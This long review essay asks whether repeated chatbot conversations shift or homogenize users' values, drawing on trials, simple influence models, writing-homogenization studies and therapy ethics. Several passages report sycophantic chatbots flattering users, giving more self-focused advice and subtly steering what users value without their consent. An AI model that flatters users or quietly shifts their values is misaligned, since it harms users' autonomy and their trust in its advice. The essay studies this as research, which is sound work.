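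Randomly assigning people to chatbots that behave differently is closer to the design a study of values needs. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people.

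This trial measured "self-enhancement" in the sense of rating oneself above the average person, which is unrelated to Schwartz's value of the same name. It included no value questionnaire. The sycophantic version's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions'. A value questionnaire at the start and end would have shown whether three weeks of such advice made people care more about their own success and less about other people's welfare.

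In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had the person's answers to a long survey about themselves, and a third had neither. With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and said they were readier to take its advice. Closeness rose no faster with the version that remembered earlier sessions. The study had no group that did not use a chatbot, so it is hard to rule out that answering the same questions five times changed people's answers. It measured outcomes including disclosure, closeness and comfort with asking for advice, but it did not measure values.

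Other long trials, such as the Therabot trial, have focused on mental health. The six-week trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested whether an app with a chatbot coach called Sunnie improved students' well-being or kept it from declining.

### Repeated use compared with a single conversation

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared a month of chatbot conversations with a single conversation. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session and returned about a month later. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They also randomly assigned people to discuss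 emotional or political topics.

The warm versions became less appealing with time, and their lead over the cold ones in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Yet people who had used a warm version for a month were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship and 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious. Neither effect was significant in people who had talked with a warm version only once.

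Of these results, the ones on consciousness most resemble value drift, because a general belief shifted after conversations about other things. But they don't quite show that the effect built up, because the people with a month of use answered right after their last conversation, while those with a single session answered a month after theirs. One conversation might have shifted beliefs just as much at first, with the effect then fading. Measuring beliefs right after the single session would have settled this.

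In both studies, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of their conversations. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after one session, which suggests that attachment builds up. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two studies, so differences between the groups may have contributed to this result. Kirk and colleagues also measured loneliness, depression and well-being, but not values.

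Some effects do not grow with repeated use. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the sycophantic chatbot's effect on whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted. Over the weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot but did not become more certain of their own views. Growing attachment is therefore not evidence that values are changing at the same pace.

### When small changes add up

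Whether conversations add up depends heavily on how much of each change survives until the next one. Suppose every conversation moves one of Mira's values by *s* points in the same direction, and a share *r* of any change survives to the next conversation. The latest conversation then contributes *s*, the one before it *r* × *s*, the one before that *r*² × *s*, and so on. After *n* conversations, the total is:

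Total change = *s* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is below 1, the total levels off at *s* ÷ (1 − *r*). Suppose she talks with a chatbot daily and each conversation moves her by 0.01 points on a six-point scale. If half of the change fades by the next day, the total levels off at 0.02 points. If only 3% fades, it levels off at about 0.33 points. If nothing fades, she will have moved 2 points after 200 conversations.

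Hackenburg and colleagues' result implies roughly the middle figure, because losing 3% a day for 30 days leaves about 40%. But that result concerns attitudes to political issues, and people may lose much of the change in the first few days and little after that. The shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured had mostly disappeared by the next task. If *r* is that close to zero for values, daily use would shift Mira's values briefly each day but cause no drift.

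The calculation also assumes that every conversation has the same effect. The hundredth suggestion to think of her own needs may do less than the first because she has heard it before, or more if she has begun to act on it and liked the result.

### The missing trial

A trial that measured value drift directly would let people use a chatbot as they pleased for about six months. The researchers would randomly assign each person a version of the chatbot. When a user describes a family conflict, one version might tend to raise independence first, and another might start with obligations to others. A third group would use no chatbot, or at least none supplied by the researchers.

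The existing trials each have some of these features:

| Trial | What the researchers assigned at random | Length of use | Group without a chatbot | Follow-up after use stopped | Values measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | Topic, and text or voice | 28 days | No | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues, month-long study | Warmth, topic and memory | 4 weeks | No | No | No |
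| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | 3 weeks | Yes | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Type of personalization | 5 days | No | No | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal issue or hobbies, and the chatbot's instructions | One conversation | No | 2–3 weeks | No |

The versions would have to differ in values and as little as possible in anything else, which is difficult. When Kirk and colleagues made their model more relationship-seeking, it also became much more sycophantic. The researchers would also need to check the values each version expressed in real conversations, since a model can stop expressing the values it was instructed to have after a few turns, or adopt the user's instead.

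Participants would complete Schwartz's questionnaire at least twice before the trial, every month during it, and again three and six months after losing access. They would also give their views on specific family dilemmas, so the researchers could tell a change in judgment from a change in priorities. If the two chatbot groups moved apart, each toward the values of its own version, that would be value convergence. If both moved in the same direction relative to people without a chatbot, the cause would be something the versions had in common. A difference that disappeared after access ended would suggest that the conversations had only kept participants thinking about certain values.

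The trial would be large but feasible. It would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups. That difference is about 0.08 points on Rahman and colleagues' measure of personal focus. Adjusting for participants' starting values would reduce the number to roughly 1,100 per group, if scores six months apart correlate at .56. A trial with three groups would then need about 3,300 people, fewer than Kirk and colleagues recruited across their two studies.

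Keeping people in the trial would be harder. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 15.7% of participants with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions in three weeks. At that rate, fewer than a quarter would remain after six months, although using a chatbot at will is less of a burden than scheduled sessions. Researchers would also have to record any other chatbots participants used during the trial.

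Dropout could bias the result as well as shrink the sample. If Mira got the version that favours independence and found it cold toward her family, she might stop using it, just as some clients leave therapists whose values differ from their own. The people who stayed would be those who already agreed with their version. Researchers would therefore have to keep measuring the values of everyone they assigned, including those who stopped using the chatbot in the first week.

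## Whether users as a group would become more alike

Even if a trial showed that chatbots cause value drift, their users might not become more alike. Homogenization is a reduction in the differences between people across a population. In the earlier example, Mira rates conformity 5 on a six-point scale and Daniel rates it 2. If both ratings shifted equally in the same direction, they would still be 3 points apart. If Mira's fell to 4.5 and Daniel's rose to 2.5, they would be only 2 points apart, which is homogenization even though their average is the same as before.

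Value convergence between clients and their therapists doesn't imply that clients become more alike either. Suppose Mira rates conformity 5 and her therapist rates it 2, while Daniel rates it 2 and his therapist rates it 5. If both clients come to share their therapists' ratings, each pair has converged completely, but Mira and Daniel still differ by 3 points.

### A simple model of repeated influence

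A small model shows how repeated influence could change the spread of users' values. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Users start at different positions on one value, and the variance of those positions (their average squared distance from the group's mean) is 1. In every round, each user talks to a helper whose own position is *m* and closes a share *k* of the gap:

New position = old position + *k* × (*m* − old position)

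With *k* = 0.1, 90% of the gap between a user and the chatbot remains after one round, 81% after two, and 0.9²⁰, or about 12.2%, after twenty. If all users talk to the same chatbot, *m* is the same for everyone, so the differences between users shrink in the same proportion. Variance is in squared units, so after twenty rounds it falls from 1 to 0.122², or about 0.015. With a chatbot at 4, Mira would then be at 4.12 and Daniel at 3.76.

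If each client instead has a separate therapist, chosen at random, and the therapists' values vary as much as the clients' do, then after 20 rounds a client's position is 12.2% their own starting position and 87.8% their therapist's. The variance among clients is 0.122² + 0.878², or about 0.79, times its starting value. The clients have lost nearly all their original differences, but the differences between therapists have largely replaced them.

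After a single round, the variance is 0.9² = 0.81 with the shared chatbot and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 with separate therapists. The two would be hard to distinguish in an experiment with one conversation. The shared chatbot differs because it repeatedly pulls everyone toward the same point.

Real therapists probably vary less than their clients, as Farson's study suggests. If the standard deviation of the therapists' values were half that of the clients', the variance after 20 rounds would be about 0.21. Therapists with similar outlooks would therefore make their clients more alike, though much less than one shared chatbot would.

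A chatbot that mirrors its users changes their values less. If it always expresses a value halfway between the user's and *m*, the user closes a tenth of half the gap, which is the same as *k* = 0.05. If it fully mirrors its users, it doesn't shift their values at all.

| Helper | Variance after 1 round | Variance after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One shared chatbot | 0.81 | 0.015 |
| Separate therapists who vary as much as clients | 0.82 | 0.79 |
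| One shared chatbot, halfway mirroring | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| One shared chatbot, full mirroring | 1 | 1 |

People may also move back between conversations, for instance because they go home to the same family and friends as before. Suppose that in each round users also close a share *r* of the gap to the value they started with. (In the earlier formula for drift, *r* was the share of a change that survived. Here it is the rate of return.) In the long run, the push and the return balance, and each user settles at a weighted average:

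Long-run position = (*k* × *m* + *r* × starting position) ÷ (*k* + *r*)

Because *m* is the same for everyone, only the starting positions still differ, and the variance settles at (*r* ÷ (*k* + *r*))². With *k* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.4, this is (0.4 ÷ 0.5)², or 0.64.

| Rate of return *r*, with *k* = 0.1 | How far users end up toward *m* | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.64 |
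| 0.1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 77% | 0.05 |

In the top row, only the latest conversation matters, so the variance stays at 0.81 however many conversations users have. The bottom row uses the 3% daily loss estimated earlier for political attitudes, and most of the differences between users disappear. But if each conversation closed only 0.5% of the gap, the same daily loss would leave a variance of 0.73. Researchers therefore need to measure the ratio of push to recovery, because a large effect straight after a conversation means little if people recover quickly, and a tiny one could matter if they hardly recover at all.

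Another assumption of the model is that people move the same fraction of the way toward the chatbot's position, however far away they start. If they instead reject views too far from their own, as some psychologists expect in therapy, distant users would stay where they are, though most users might still gather around the chatbot's position.

### Stories and essays

Most of the direct evidence of homogenization is about what people write. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Evaluators found these stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially those by less creative writers. But the stories were also more similar to one another. University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* explains why this similarity could keep increasing.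 Writers who learn that AI improves their stories have a reason to use it more, and each of them loses little from the reduced variety.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether AI makes people from different cultures write more alike. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks off. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. On a measure where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward American writing more than they moved American writing toward Indian writing.

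Some of the changes were in content. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another who wrote with AI described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Style changed too. A simple statistical model correctly classified the writer of an email as Indian or American 82.9% of the time when the writer had no suggestions, but only 60% of the time when they did. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the participants who had suggestions.

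The same participants filled in a short version of Schwartz's values survey after writing. Agarwal and colleagues used it to confirm that the Indians and Americans had different values, and found differences on eight of the ten. Comparing the answers of people who had written with and without suggestions would have been a small but direct test of whether values had also become more alike.

The results depend a good deal on how researchers measure similarity. Most of these studies convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how close the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that some versions of this measure mostly track text length. An earlier study by Liu had concluded that conservatives on a Reddit forum began to write more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced every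 comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals remained. On two technical question-and-answer sites, an apparent rise in similarity after ChatGPT's release came from answers getting longer.

This casts more doubt on studies that compare a website before and after ChatGPT than on randomized experiments. Liu and Shu also re-analysed 293 stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment and found that the stories written with AI ideas were still more alike under all three embedding models. One common correction reversed the result, but they attribute this to a flaw in the correction, and they found the original result again when they used a measure without that flaw.

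### Why similar text does not prove similar values

People can express different ideas in similar words. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, tested this with 61,565 programs that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Wording is easier to separate from approach in code than in prose. After ChatGPT's release, the programs in a contest became more alike in wording, such as variable names and the commands for drawing graphs, but the variety of approaches to the problem did not change significantly.

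The most striking convergence was on the "seed", a number programmers often set so that a random process gives the same result each time. Any number will do. Many programmers already chose 42, a joke from a comic novel, but by May 2026 it appeared in 91.9% of the programs that set a seed.

In contests where more of the code seemed to come from AI, both the wording and the approaches were more alike, though the link was only about half as strong for approaches, which were somewhat more alike. Kaggle also rewards people for beating each other, which gives them a reason to try something different. Mira has no similar incentive to approach her relationship with her mother differently from other people.

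Burtch suggests that the choices people make themselves stay diverse, while the ones they leave to the AI converge. For example, Mira might decide what to tell her mother and ask a chatbot only for the wording. If a thousand daughters did the same, their messages could all begin "I love you, and this isn't easy to say," even if half were leaving home and half were staying. If Mira instead asks what she should do, she hands over part of the decision as well, and Burtch expects users' approaches to converge when they defer to the AI like this.

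Advice on personal dilemmas is therefore a more worrying use of chatbots than help with wording. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most studies of writing, the person stays in charge of the task and the AI only makes suggestions, so we can learn little from them about the effects of advice. Similar wording may still matter a little, since people sometimes come to believe what they have written, but to find out, researchers have to measure beliefs or values separately from wording.

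### Whether opinions become more alike

Studies of opinions come closer to the question. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbots, and the rest discussed travel. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade.

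The researchers compared the results with earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as in the polls. But the spread of opinions, measured as the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after the conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations.

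The rise in spread was not clearly different from the change among people who had talked about travel (p = .07), so it does not show that chatbots drive people apart. But there is no sign that they brought people together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the reason, though they did not test this. A simpler difference from group discussion is that chatbot users do not hear from one another. People in a group hear one another's reasons, and someone with an unusual view soon finds out how unusual it is.

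Other research on group discussion gives the contrast some support. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that after people deliberated, the variance of their opinions fell by more than 10% on 45% of survey items, compared with 14% of items in the control group. Variance fell by some amount on 40 of the 44 items among people who deliberated, but this is weaker evidence because it rose on only one item in the control group. Answering the same questions twice may be enough to narrow opinions a little.

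### What the shift toward personal focus means for spread

These studies measured attitudes, while Rahman and colleagues measured value priorities. They found a common shift toward personal focus but no detectable convergence in how people ordered their values.

Two different processes could produce this result. The conversation might raise everyone's personal focus by about the same amount, say 0.4 points, whatever they valued before. Or it might pull everyone toward a particular position, as in the model above. In the second case, if the average person starts at −0.4 and the chatbots express a position of +1.6, an average shift of 0.4 would close a fifth of the 2-point gap, so the differences between people on this scale should also shrink by a fifth.

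The experiment was too small to show whether the conversations shifted everyone by the same amount or pulled everyone toward one point. When the researchers pooled the three chatbot groups, the spread right after the conversation had fallen by about 10% of its starting level relative to the readers, which could easily be chance. If people had such conversations for years and the effects lasted, only a pull toward one point would shrink the differences between them.

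Right after the conversation, chatbot users' rankings of their values had become slightly less alike than the readers' (p = .037), but this was one of several such tests, and the difference was gone by the next task. Tiredness might explain the later narrowing in how strongly chatbot users favoured some values over others. People who have typed to a chatbot for ten minutes may give less varied ratings half an hour into a study, whatever the chatbot wrote.

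### Simulated populations

Simulations can run for many more rounds than experiments usually do, but language models play the people in them. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 simulated people based on respondents to the World Values Survey. The simulated people talked in pairs about topics such as remote work and the retirement age, averaging about six conversations each. Another AI model then judged which values each one expressed.

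Only 2 to 6% of the characters drifted from the values they had expressed in their first two conversations, but the population as a whole ended up quite different from the survey. At the start, 19.8% of the characters had moderate positions on both of the survey's main dimensions, one covering tradition and religion and the other covering security and self-expression. By the end, only 6.6 to 13.0% did, depending on which model played them.

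More than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values from the outset, so most of the collective distortion was there before small individual changes could add up. The population did not simply become more uniform either, because several combinations of values that were rare in the survey became more common. These simulations are weak evidence about human users. If a model can't play a person with moderate values for two conversations, its behaviour over many conversations is a poor guide to what would happen to such a person.

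### The lock-in hypothesis

In the simple model, the chatbot's position never changes. In reality, developers train new chatbots on what people write and on which answers they prefer, so users also influence chatbots. Suppose a chatbot adopted the average position of its users before every round. With *k* = 0.1, the variance would still fall to 0.015 after 20 rounds, but the average would not move. Researchers who measured only averages would therefore miss that users had become more alike.

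Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback could make a whole population settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps making noisy measurements of it, which alone would eventually lead them to the right answer. In every round, the AI combines all the users' beliefs and reports the result, and the users adjust their beliefs in response.

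The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. If Mira believes something, the AI includes her belief in its report, and she takes the report as independent confirmation. She becomes more confident, which makes the next report more confident too. Let *N* be the number of users and the AI together, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. In one trip from the users to the AI and back, the borrowed confidence is multiplied by:

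(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is above 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence comes in, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If it is below 1, the echo dies down and everyone eventually reaches the right answer. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to push the result above 1. A billion users would not necessarily do so, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group.

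The model applies to questions with a correct answer, and "How much do I owe my parents?" may not have one. Still, something similar could happen with values. Mira may take a chatbot's advice as an outside view when it partly reflects what people like her have already told it. The model also assumes that users never allow for this, but someone who knows that the AI learned from people like her could give its agreement less weight.

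Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 characters repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their views. On four contested topics, the characters ended up clustered near one end of the range of opinion. But the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both the characters and the authority, and the characters had instructions on how much to trust the authority. The agreement may therefore partly reflect the model's own tendencies.

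Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a public website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of three dates when the site switched to a new model version, as the hypothesis predicts. The evidence was weaker when they followed the same heavy users over time (p = .07).

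The paper calls this evidence preliminary, because other things may have changed on the same dates. The evidence also shows what people brought up, not what they valued. If Mira writes only about her flat for a month, the variety of her concepts falls, but her values may be unchanged. Likewise, a thousand people who all ask about abortion could hold very different views on it.

### Competing chatbots, personalization and other people

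Competition between companies might preserve differences, since people who use different chatbots would move toward different positions. In the simple model, this depends on how far apart the chatbots are. If half of all users have a chatbot half a standard deviation above the average user, and the other half have one equally far below, the variance after 20 rounds is about 0.21, compared with 0.015 for a single chatbot. If the two chatbots are only a tenth of a standard deviation from the average, the variance is about 0.02, and having two companies makes almost no difference.

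The evidence so far suggests that leading chatbots influence people in similar ways. In Rahman and colleagues' study, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moved participants in almost the same direction, within about 10 degrees of one another on Schwartz's circle. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how six models from six companies changed opinions, even though participants liked some much better than others. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation of group discussions, found highly correlated results for a European, a Chinese and an American model.

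Using several assistants at once might help if they differ enough. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment comparing writers who have no AI, one general assistant, or two assistants with different roles. The reasoning is that two assistants could expose writers to a wider range of ideas, though they could also distract them. For values, different roles may not be enough, because a "critic" and a "coach" built on the same model could both assume that Mira's independence comes first.

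Personalization preserves differences between users to the extent that it makes a chatbot mirror them. With full mirroring, the variance stays at 1 (bottom row of the first table). Qiu and colleagues object that personalization only replaces one echo chamber for everybody with one for each user. Mira and Daniel would remain different from each other, but each would keep hearing their own views. Current chatbots mirror their users only partly, though, and halfway mirroring still reduced the variance to 0.13 in the model.

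Family, friends and colleagues are probably the strongest counterforce, and they make up much of what *r* stands for. Mira's and Daniel's mothers both notice when their children change and have views on it, but they want different things. Because these pressures are specific to each person, unlike a shared chatbot's, they tend to restore differences between users.

They could also weaken. In the four-week trial described earlier, people who discussed personal topics with a chatbot became more inclined to confide in an AI and less inclined to confide in a human. If that continued, *k* would rise and *r* would fall. And if Mira's mother starts asking the same chatbot how to deal with Mira, the family's influence will no longer be independent of the chatbot.

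News, television and social media expose people to views that their chatbot would not raise, but a programme that millions watch can also pull its viewers toward one position. People already influenced one another on a large scale before chatbots existed, so chatbots are best compared with the influences they add to or replace.

### What population surveys would have to show

Researchers could test whether a population is becoming more alike by surveying the same people about their values year after year, provided they report the spread of answers as well as the average. The twelve years of Dutch data described earlier end in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, and could serve as a baseline. Later surveys could compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who rarely use chatbots. If chatbots make their users' values more alike, the spread should narrow more among the heavy users, and their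 values should move toward those that chatbots express.

Convergence across the whole population would not be enough to show that AI caused it. With text length held constant, Liu and Shu found that left-wing and right-wing users of two political forums on Reddit came to write more alike between 2019 and 2022. The distance between the two camps fell by 88% in one forum and 69% in the other, but it had stopped falling by the time ChatGPT appeared. Anyone who compared only 2019 with 2024 would have seen a large convergence and might well have attributed it to AI.

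## When influence on someone's values is acceptable

If Mira's therapist did change her view of what daughters owe their parents, that would not automatically be wrong. A therapist who convinces a suicidal client that life is worth living also influences what the client cares about, and few people would object.

Writers on the ethics of therapy use the term "value conversion" for a client's adoption of the therapist's values. In a 1986 article, the psychologist Alan Tjeltveit tried to distinguish appropriate from inappropriate influence. The usual worry is that value conversion reduces a client's autonomy. Mira asked for help because she slept badly and cried at work, not because she wanted a new outlook on family life. She can't easily resist an influence that neither she nor her therapist has noticed.

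### Keeping values out, or disclosing them

Some people think therapists should keep their values out of therapy. Bascuñán, Martínez and Jiménez-Molina (2023) interviewed 13 former clients in Chile and 15 directors of centres that train therapists. Some of the clients, but only one of the directors, saw therapy as technical work in which values play no part. One client compared a good therapist to a dentist who knows how to pull a tooth.

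People disagree about what a healthy relationship with one's parents is, although they agree on what a healthy tooth is. Tjeltveit, in *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy*, imagines a client who feels horrible and asks, "What should I do?" In Tjeltveit's view, any response represents some ethical position. Telling the client to honour their marriage vows obviously does. Even a seemingly neutral question, such as how long they have felt this way, may convey values so common in a culture that nobody notices them. Therapists who serve only the goals a client has chosen are also acting on a value, namely that clients should choose.

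Defenders of neutrality can reply that an ideal is worth pursuing even if nobody fully achieves it. As one of the Chilean therapists put it, "if neutrality is not possible, abstinence is necessary". Mira's therapist may be unable to stop preferring independence, but can avoid recommending the flat and make a point of asking about the brother. This approach is sensible, but it limits only the influence the therapist notices. Even Carl Rogers, who meant to be non-directive, responded selectively to what a client said.

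Most people would also want neutrality to have limits. Tjeltveit describes a therapist who treated a man, at his own request, for sexual behaviour toward boys. The psychotherapy researcher Hans Strupp asked whether the therapist would have helped if the man had wanted more success in approaching boys. Strupp thought not, and considered it right for the values of the therapist and society to override the client's goal. In less extreme cases, neutrality can drive clients away. *Ethical dilemmas in the development of college psychological counseling* argues that clients who expect guidance from an authority may give up on a counsellor who rigidly refuses to provide any.

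Perhaps therapists should disclose their values if they can't keep them out of therapy. One of the Chilean therapists does this at the start, so that clients can decide whether to go ahead. But therapists can only disclose the values they know they hold, and disclosure may itself influence the client. If Mira hears in her first session that her therapist sees independence as part of growing up, she may mistake this for a professional finding.

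Mira would at least know whose opinion it was, and could discount it or look for someone else. This protects her only if she feels able to raise a disagreement. Most of the Chilean clients said that if their values conflicted with the therapist's, they would stop coming without mentioning the conflict.

### Values that belong to mental health

A third position is that therapists may promote some values because mental health depends on them. Strupp called these values "essential", in contrast to the therapist's "optional" personal convictions, and included people's right to freedom and independence among them. In Jensen and Bergin's 1988 survey of US therapists, 96% agreed that autonomy is important for a mentally healthy way of life. On this view, Mira's therapist may encourage independence as openly as a doctor encourages exercise.

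Tjeltveit objects that agreement among therapists doesn't show they are right. They may have learned the same values from their teachers or their culture. The psychiatrist Varma questioned how far Western therapy, with its emphasis on autonomy, suits India, where people depend on each other more.

The best reply is to make a narrower claim, based on Tjeltveit's distinction between freedom from serious psychological problems and ideal human functioning. Nearly everyone agrees that it is good not to be severely depressed, but when the psychologist Marie Jahoda looked for agreement among therapists about "positive mental health" in 1958, she found none. A therapist therefore has good grounds for promoting sleep, safety and relief from despair, but much weaker grounds for promoting a particular kind of family life.

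Autonomy is hard to classify because the word has at least two meanings. It can mean the ability to make one's own decisions or putting one's own wishes ahead of other people's. If Mira thinks it over and decides to stay with her parents, she has exercised that ability without changing her priorities. Some of the therapists Bascuñán and colleagues interviewed defined autonomy in relation to the common good, which would easily allow for her decision. Therapists can support a client's ability to decide without trying to raise the priority she gives to self-direction.

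Hamilton (2013), in *The frustrations of virtue*, agrees that values are inescapable in therapy but rejects the idea that they are mostly arbitrary preferences. If Hamilton is right, a therapist and client can discuss the reasons for a value. Mira could then say why she changed her mind and whether she still finds the reasons convincing. Changing her mind this way seems much less troubling than absorbing her therapist's tastes.

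### Bergin and Ellis on religion

The best-known dispute about therapists' values concerned religion. In 1980 the psychotherapy researcher Allen Bergin argued that therapists were imposing secular values on religious clients without acknowledging it. In *Psychotherapy and Religious Values* (2016), a tribute to Bergin, his co-author Richards writes that Bergin shared many of the profession's values but thought they left out much that believers care about, such as obedience to God, self-sacrifice and marital fidelity. Bergin wanted therapists to be more open about their values and more respectful of religious clients. He also proposed testable hypotheses, for example that clients become less disturbed when therapists encourage them to forgive their parents.

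Albert Ellis, one of the therapists in the Gloria films, wrote a reply. Psychology Today's *A Tale of Scientific Bias, Controversy, and Discovery* quotes his claim that devout or dogmatic religion "is in many respects equivalent to irrational thinking and emotional disturbance". He expected less religious people to be healthier. Bergin answered that little research supported this, and that religion, though not always good for people, could be "powerfully benevolent".

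Both men appealed to mental health yet reached opposite conclusions about faith, which is a serious problem for the view that therapists may promote whatever values mental health requires. In a reply to another critic, Ellis started from the modest premises that almost all humans want to stay alive, be reasonably happy and avoid needless pain, and he defined "rational" as whatever serves those aims. But a devout client may care more about obeying God than about being happy, and Ellis's definition then favors happiness over obedience.

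Research could show whether religious people are healthier on average, but that would not settle what a therapist may do. Even if believers turned out to be much happier, a therapist would not be justified in converting a client who came for help with insomnia.

### Three clients

Four questions help in judging a therapist's influence on a client's values. Did the client agree to it? Could she see it happening? Did she change her mind for reasons she can state and examine? Was the influence related to the problem she came with? These questions apply to the therapist's conduct, since clients are free to change their values for any reason.

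Suppose Mira is exhausted because she can't refuse requests. Her therapist suggests practising saying no and explains why it might help, and Mira agrees. The answer to all four questions is yes, even if she comes to value assertiveness as a result. The answers are less clear if, over several months, she also comes to rank independence above family duty, because she never agreed to that. In *Cultural suitability of schema therapy*, a clinician called Alana says that because she values independence, she struggles with clients who feel obliged to look after their families. She tries to understand their values and keeps her own to herself.

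Mira's therapist could also mention the change to her by saying, "You talk about your parents differently now. Is that a change you want?" In the first session, nobody can list every value that therapy might affect, so the therapist has to ask for consent again as therapy continues.

Leah, another invented client, grew up in a strict religious community and has panic attacks about having sinned. *Value-Sensitive Therapy* uses the cases of three ultra-Orthodox Jewish patients to argue that therapists can treat such people without demeaning or discounting their beliefs. Leah's therapist could work on the panic without trying to change her faith. If Leah then spends a year reading and arguing with herself, and decides to leave the community, the therapist has done nothing wrong. If the therapist instead keeps hinting that her religion is making her ill, the influence is related to her problem,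 but it is hidden and she has not agreed to it. Leah could also lose her family and friends if she leaves, and she may not be able to go back. The harder a change is to undo, the more certain a therapist should be that the client is making it for her own reasons.

Tom, another invented client, becomes depressed after losing his job, and by the end of therapy he votes for a different party. A therapist who argued for that party would fail on nearly every question, since Tom came for help with depression. But political influence can be subtler. *Value Work*, based on interviews with 51 US therapists, describes how they turn political remarks into conversations about personal, moral or existential values. If Tom is furious about the factory closing, his therapist might ask what fairness means to him. This avoids an argument, but it may also suggest that the problem lies in Tom's outlook and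 not in how the company treated him. Critics of therapy have long made this complaint.

Therapists may have trouble noticing such influence because they rarely discuss it. *Psykologers opplevelse av hvordan deres politiske verdier påvirker terapi* (2022), an interview study of five Norwegian psychologists, found that therapists' political beliefs may affect what they think of a client and which treatment they choose. The psychologists said that talking about politics in therapy was unusual and even uncomfortable.

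If a chatbot influences Mira in the same way, the answers to these questions are less favorable than they are for her therapist. The influence may well be related to her problem, and she may have good reasons for her new view. But she agreed only to get help with a message to her mother, and she can't easily tell that the chatbot favors independence.

### Safeguards in therapy

Therapists' professional codes differ in how they address the imposition of values. Under the American Counseling Association's 2014 code, counsellors should be aware of their own values and "avoid imposing" them. *Attitudes About Informed Consent* quotes the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's commitment to "respect for the client's right to be self-governing". The American Psychological Association's code requires informed consent, but also lets psychologists consider "the dictates of their own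 conscience" when making professional decisions.

The codes differ most on referral. Barnett and Teehan (2022) explain in *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy* that the American Counseling Association forbids counsellors to refer a client elsewhere "based solely on the counselor's personally held values". The American Psychological Association has no such rule. Referral can protect a gay client from a hostile therapist, but therapists can also use it to turn gay clients away. Barnett and Teehan describe a graduate programme that dismissed a student who insisted she had a right to tell gay clients that being gay is immoral.

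| Safeguard | In therapy | Closest counterpart for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | A professional body writes it and can discipline members | The developer writes its own document and enforces it |
| Informed consent | The therapist explains the treatment and the client can ask questions | Terms of use and published documents, which users have to find for themselves |
| Supervision | A colleague or supervisor discusses particular clients | Testing before release and automated monitoring |
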